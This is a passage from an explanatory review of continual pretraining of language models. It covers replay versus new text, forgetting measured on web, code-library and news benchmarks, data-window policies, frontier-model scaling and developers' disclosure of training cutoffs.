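Li and colleagues also measured how well the 3-billion-weight models predict four kinds of specialised text: accepted answers on a mathematics forum, accepted answers on the programming forum Stack Overflow, and manuals for successive versions of the software libraries NumPy and PyTorch. The table shows the same-month scores with 440 billion tokens and a learning rate that does not decay from month to month.

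| Text | New text only | Replay, half new text | Replay, all months equal | From scratch every two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics answers | 0.030 | −0.008 | −0.025 | −0.028 |
| NumPy manuals | 0.070 | 0.038 | 0.038 | 0.008 |
| Stack Overflow answers | 0.045 | 0.065 | 0.087 | 0.056 |
| PyTorch manuals | −0.002 | 0.032 | 0.119 | 0.057 |

Replay improved the scores on mathematics and NumPy and worsened them on Stack Overflow and PyTorch. Mathematics changes slowly, and the crawls from before February 2016 were the most useful for it. NumPy is older than PyTorch and is most prominent in the earlier crawls. Models that trained only on new text got better at predicting NumPy's manuals until about 2016, then steadily worse until 2024.

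On the PyTorch and Stack Overflow tests, scores got worse as updates included more old text. PyTorch came out in 2016, so replaying text from 2013 to 2015 uses part of each month's training budget on pages that cannot mention it. Answers on Stack Overflow also change quickly as programming tools change.

The from-scratch scores on mathematics are negative, meaning that the earlier models in the series beat the July 2024 reference model even though it had trained on more and newer text. On this subject, a developer who retrained from scratch on an equal mix of all months would have had a negative retraining gain.

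Facts were easier to keep than the wording of old crawls. On names in Wikipedia passages that had not changed between versions, the backward score was 0.026 for the model trained on new text alone and 0.017 for the model with half replay. On general web text, the scores were 0.082 and 0.007. Even without replay, models often predicted a month's Wikipedia text best years after they had trained on that month's crawl. Li and colleagues suggest that later crawls still contain the facts, and that part of what a model forgets about old web pages is their formatting.

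Eleven years of updates hardly changed the models' general ability. On 22 standard tests, the model trained only on May 2013 scored 48.5 percent. The continually trained versions scored between 48.8 and 50.1 percent after the updates, and the model trained from scratch on all months scored 50.6 percent. Li and colleagues found no method that beat training from scratch on every test. For the tests that change over time, they relied on perplexity because the models were too weak for question-answering scores to show clear trends.

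### Choosing what to replay

TiC-LM samples old text at random, so it may use some of its tokens on passages the model still predicts well. *When to Review* (2026) proposes a schedule based on spaced repetition, which people use with flash cards. The schedule keeps a record for each old example and uses these records to choose which examples to repeat at a given step.

The variety of replayed data also affects forgetting. In an experiment in *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026), a model learned facts from short biographies and then trained on new ones. With the same amount of replay, the model forgot noticeably more when replay was concentrated on half of the people, with two biographies each, than when it was spread more widely.

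*Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) reports that replaying old pretraining text as 1 percent of the training mix reduced forgetting when a model was trained further on a single subject. The share in TiC-LM was 50 percent, but the two results aren't directly comparable because TiC-LM's models had to retain knowledge from 113 earlier months through 113 updates.

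### Six open models and one update

A company that adapts someone else's model usually can't replay the model's original training text, because few developers publish it. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested updating models without deliberate replay. They further trained six open models with 1 to 8 billion weights, using only web text collected after each model's cutoff, up to June 2025. The cutoff was December 2023 for five of the models and August 2024 for Gemma 3 1B.

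They then tested the original and updated models on about 35,000 news questions from Dai and colleagues' benchmark, covering 2020 to June 2025. They measured performance with an F1 score averaged over the possible answers, so that a model can't do well by always giving the most common one. The table shows how the scores changed after the update.

| Model | Original training tokens per weight | Change on questions after the cutoff | Change on questions before the cutoff |
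|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 555 | +0.09 | +0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,870 | +0.02 | 0.00 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 2,000 | +0.07 | +0.04 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 2,740 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2,800 | +0.04 | +0.02 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 7,260 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

Öncel and colleagues count five models that improved on newer questions and five that improved on older ones, though Llama 3.1 8B's improvement on older questions rounds to zero. Repeating an update changed the scores by up to 0.015, so the smallest differences in the table could be noise. The researchers reported each model at the best of several learning rates, which slightly favours the updated models.

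The old pages in new crawls help explain the lack of forgetting. Only 30 to 40 percent of the web addresses in these crawls had never appeared in an earlier one. The rest had been crawled before, though some of those pages had since changed. Updating a model on a new crawl therefore also trains it on a good deal of old text, which acts as unintended replay.

TiC-LM's crawls also contained repeat visits, and its models still forgot old web text when trained only on new crawls. The two results are compatible because Öncel and colleagues mostly ran a single update and tested facts, while Li and colleagues ran 113 updates and found that forgetting was greatest for the exact wording of old pages.

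General ability stayed about the same, with every model's average across 13 standard tests within 0.01 of the original. The largest drop was on a test of common sense, where the two OLMo 2 models lost 6 or 7 points. Those two models and Gemma gained the most from the update.

### Answers gained and answers lost

A stable average can hide many changed answers. Öncel and colleagues counted the questions that a model got wrong before the update and right afterwards (acquisition), and those that went from right to wrong (forgetting). The change in accuracy is exactly

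acquisition − forgetting.

The table shows three models on true-or-false questions about events after their cutoff, as percentages of all questions.

| Model | Acquisition | Forgetting | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 25.3 | 13.1 | +12.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0 | 14.2 | +1.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.7 | 11.8 | −1.1 |

Across 191 combinations of model, learning rate and other settings, the two rates rose together. The line that fits them best is

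forgetting = 0.60 × acquisition + 2.5 percentage points.

An update that corrects 20 percent of the answers would be expected to spoil 14.5 percent, for a net gain of 5.5 points. If an update corrects less than about 6 percent, the expected losses exceed the gains. Öncel and colleagues attribute the link between gains and losses to networks storing facts in overlapping sets of weights, so that adding a new fact disturbs old ones.

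Some of these changes probably have little to do with stored facts. The original model could not have read about events after its cutoff, so many of its correct answers to true-or-false questions about them were lucky guesses. An update that only changed which guesses were correct would still show up as both acquisition and forgetting.

Gemma 3 1B, trained at nine learning rates, answered news questions best at a moderate rate. At a rate ten times higher, its average score on standard tests was still rising, but its news score had fallen below the original model's. A developer who tunes an update on standard tests could therefore pick a learning rate that damages the model's knowledge of recent events.

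### How much of the gain is new knowledge?

On average, the models improved by 0.043 on newer questions and by 0.027 on older ones. If the gain on older questions reflects a general change in how the models answer, only about 0.016 of the gain on newer questions is specific to the new period. Öncel and colleagues instead attribute the gain on older questions mainly to the repeat visits, which would have refreshed the models' knowledge of older events.

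A second test by Öncel and colleagues makes a general improvement more likely. They wrote questions from pages published after the last crawl in the training text, so the updated models could not have read about those events either. Five of the six models still improved, and the average gain across all six was 0.028. The researchers take this as evidence that the gains don't come from memorising pages. A model can therefore improve on questions about recent events without having learned about those events.

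They also updated Llama 3.2 3B in three steps, with text from the first half of 2024, the second half of 2024 and the first half of 2025. The table shows its F1 on questions from each period.

| Questions from | Original | After first update | After second | After third | Single update on all the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–2023 | 0.536 | 0.552 | 0.550 | 0.535 | 0.538 |
| January–June 2024 | 0.482 | 0.506 | 0.512 | 0.503 | 0.509 |
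| July–December 2024 | 0.505 | 0.535 | 0.538 | 0.545 | 0.554 |
| January–June 2025 | 0.507 | 0.566 | 0.576 | 0.589 | 0.591 |

Three small updates worked about as well as one large one, and forgetting did not build up. The first update, whose text ended in June 2024, produced 0.059 of the 0.082 total gain on 2025 questions. The third update, the only one with text from 2025, added 0.013, which is within the variation between repeated runs. Most of the gain on these questions therefore came from something other than text about the events they covered, perhaps better background knowledge or a better way of answering.

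### Better text, more text and heavily trained models

Öncel and colleagues filtered new text by a score for educational value, using a strict filter that left 6 billion tokens and a looser one that left 40 billion. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 1B gained equally from both sets, while OLMo 2 1B scored 0.51 with the larger set and 0.49 with the smaller one. Training Gemma for seven passes over the smaller set added almost no further gain.

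They conclude that quality matters more than quantity. The experiment shows that the additional 34 billion lower-scoring tokens were hardly worth the extra training. To show that quality was the reason, they would also have needed to train on 6 billion lower-scoring tokens alone. The two models they tracked stopped improving within the first third of training, so a small set of ordinary text might have been enough too.

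They suggest that models differ because the more tokens per weight a model has already trained on, the less it gains from an update. A small network that has trained on trillions of tokens may have little spare capacity, so new facts displace old ones. Apart from Llama 3.1 8B, the gains on newer questions fall steadily as the number of tokens per weight rises. But with only six models, the correlation of −0.63 is not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.16). Three of the six are Llama models, which share a developer and much of their training method, so something else about them could also explain their small gains.

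### A recent window or the whole archive

Replay is used to update an existing model. A developer training a new model has to decide whether to use text from all years or only recent text, the same choice hospitals face with patient records. Thomas and colleagues compared the two options by extending their yearly pretraining runs. At each cutoff, they trained small models on web text from either all years so far or only the last five, then measured perplexity on the following year's text. They repeated this with five combinations of training settings.

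The five-year window usually did better on web text and on PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. On papers from arXiv, neither policy had a clear advantage. Thomas and colleagues suggest keeping old text but sampling it less often the older it is, much like the declining weights in the theory of drifting data.

Each of these small models trains on only a tiny part of the available text, so both policies give the model the same amount. The window does better whenever newer text is more useful per token. The result doesn't show how much a developer would lose by running short of text. Llama 3.1 8B trained on about 15 trillion tokens, as many as in all of FineWeb, a filtered collection of English text from 96 web crawls. At that scale, a five-year window might not contain enough good text, and the developer would need the older years just for quantity.

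A developer can compare policies by testing them on recent text. Thomas and colleagues found that the policy with the lower perplexity on the latest year's text was also better on the next year's text in 97 percent of cases. On web text, a five-year-old evaluation picked the better policy only 51 percent of the time, which is about chance. On PubMed and arXiv, old evaluations were almost as good as new ones.

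They also trained each finished model further on 1.6 million tokens of PubMed or arXiv text from a single year. Text from the current year worked better than five-year-old text at every cutoff. The newest year was always the best choice on PubMed, but in only 12 of 18 cases on arXiv. There, choosing the year that gave the best score on current papers instead cut the average shortfall from the ideal choice by 87 percent.

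### Which examples to label for fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on expert-labelled examples raises the same question, except that each example costs money. Thomas and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on records of software vulnerabilities to name the type of programming mistake behind each one. They used a fixed number of examples, drawn either from all earlier years or from only the latest year, and tested the model on the following year.

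The newest examples performed best in all 20 combinations of four test years (2022 to 2025) and five numbers of examples, by an average of 2.63 percentage points. This result can help a company decide which records its experts should label next. It is less useful to a company that already has labels for older records, because the test didn't compare the newest examples alone with the newest and older ones together.

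### Would the results hold for frontier models?

The largest model in these time-based experiments has 8 billion weights, and the most capable commercial models are probably far larger. Several findings suggest forgetting would be a smaller problem for them. *Forgetting in Language Models* argues that a network with enough capacity should be able to learn new data without changing its predictions on old data. In the scaling-law study, small models lost up to 80 percent of their pretraining progress when they trained further on scientific papers, and larger models kept more. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) reports only low-to-moderate forgetting when developers train a general model further on one field, with slightly less in larger models.

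Developers have also run continued pretraining at a much larger scale, though to adapt models to languages and regions rather than to newer text. *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) describes further training of models with 30 billion and 120 billion weights to strengthen their Southeast Asian languages. *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026) describes training a model on another trillion tokens to adapt it to Singapore and its neighbours. It reports clear gains on regional tests, which appeared early and stayed stable, and competitive general performance. These projects show that large updates are feasible without obvious damage, but not how well such a model would learn a year of news or what would happen after ten updates in a row.

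The size of the benefit is harder to predict than the damage. An update could do little for a frontier model if heavily trained models gain less, but the six-model study can't separate the effect of heavy training from other differences between the models. The study's news questions also have short answers, while a frontier model works for hours on software projects, where outdated knowledge of a library may matter more than missing a news event. TiC-LM's results on PyTorch suggest that updates with mostly new text would help with such projects, although predicting the text of a manual is much easier than writing working code.

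The savings would probably also be smaller than TiC-LM's factor of 2.6, which doesn't include the training that follows pretraining. Before release, developers fine-tune a pretrained model to follow instructions and then train it on people's preferences between answers. They have to repeat both stages after updating the pretrained model. Öncel and colleagues did this for two of their updated models. The gains remained after instruction training. Preference training then raised the score of OLMo 2 7B and slightly lowered that of Llama 3.1 8B.

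### What developers disclose

Companies publish training cutoffs but little about how they move them forward. Anthropic's specification page *Claude Fable 5* gives a release date of 9 June 2026 and a training cutoff of January 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* gives a release date of 1 September 2026 and a cutoff of June 2026. The cutoff moved forward five months between releases twelve weeks apart, and the gap between cutoff and release shrank from over four months to about two. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a cutoff of 30 April 2026.

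A new version of a model doesn't always have newer training data. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives January 2026 as the cutoff for three models, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. Several models with the same cutoff could share a pretrained base, and a cutoff that moves by five months in twelve weeks could come from continued pretraining. But separate training runs that overlapped in time could also produce both patterns, so the dates alone don't show which method a company used. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a news article on the release of Claude Opus 5, says Anthropic disclosed little about how it built that model beyond the general sources of its data and a few aspects of training.

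The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form, which includes a field for the latest date of data collection. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider that trains a model on additional data must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the new data materially change its content.

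Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) explain in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* that these summaries are meant to help people exercise their rights, especially over copyright and personal data. An updated summary can show that a developer added newer text. To judge whether the developer followed a recipe like TiC-LM's, outsiders would also need to know the share of replayed text, the learning rate, and the scores on older material before and after the update.
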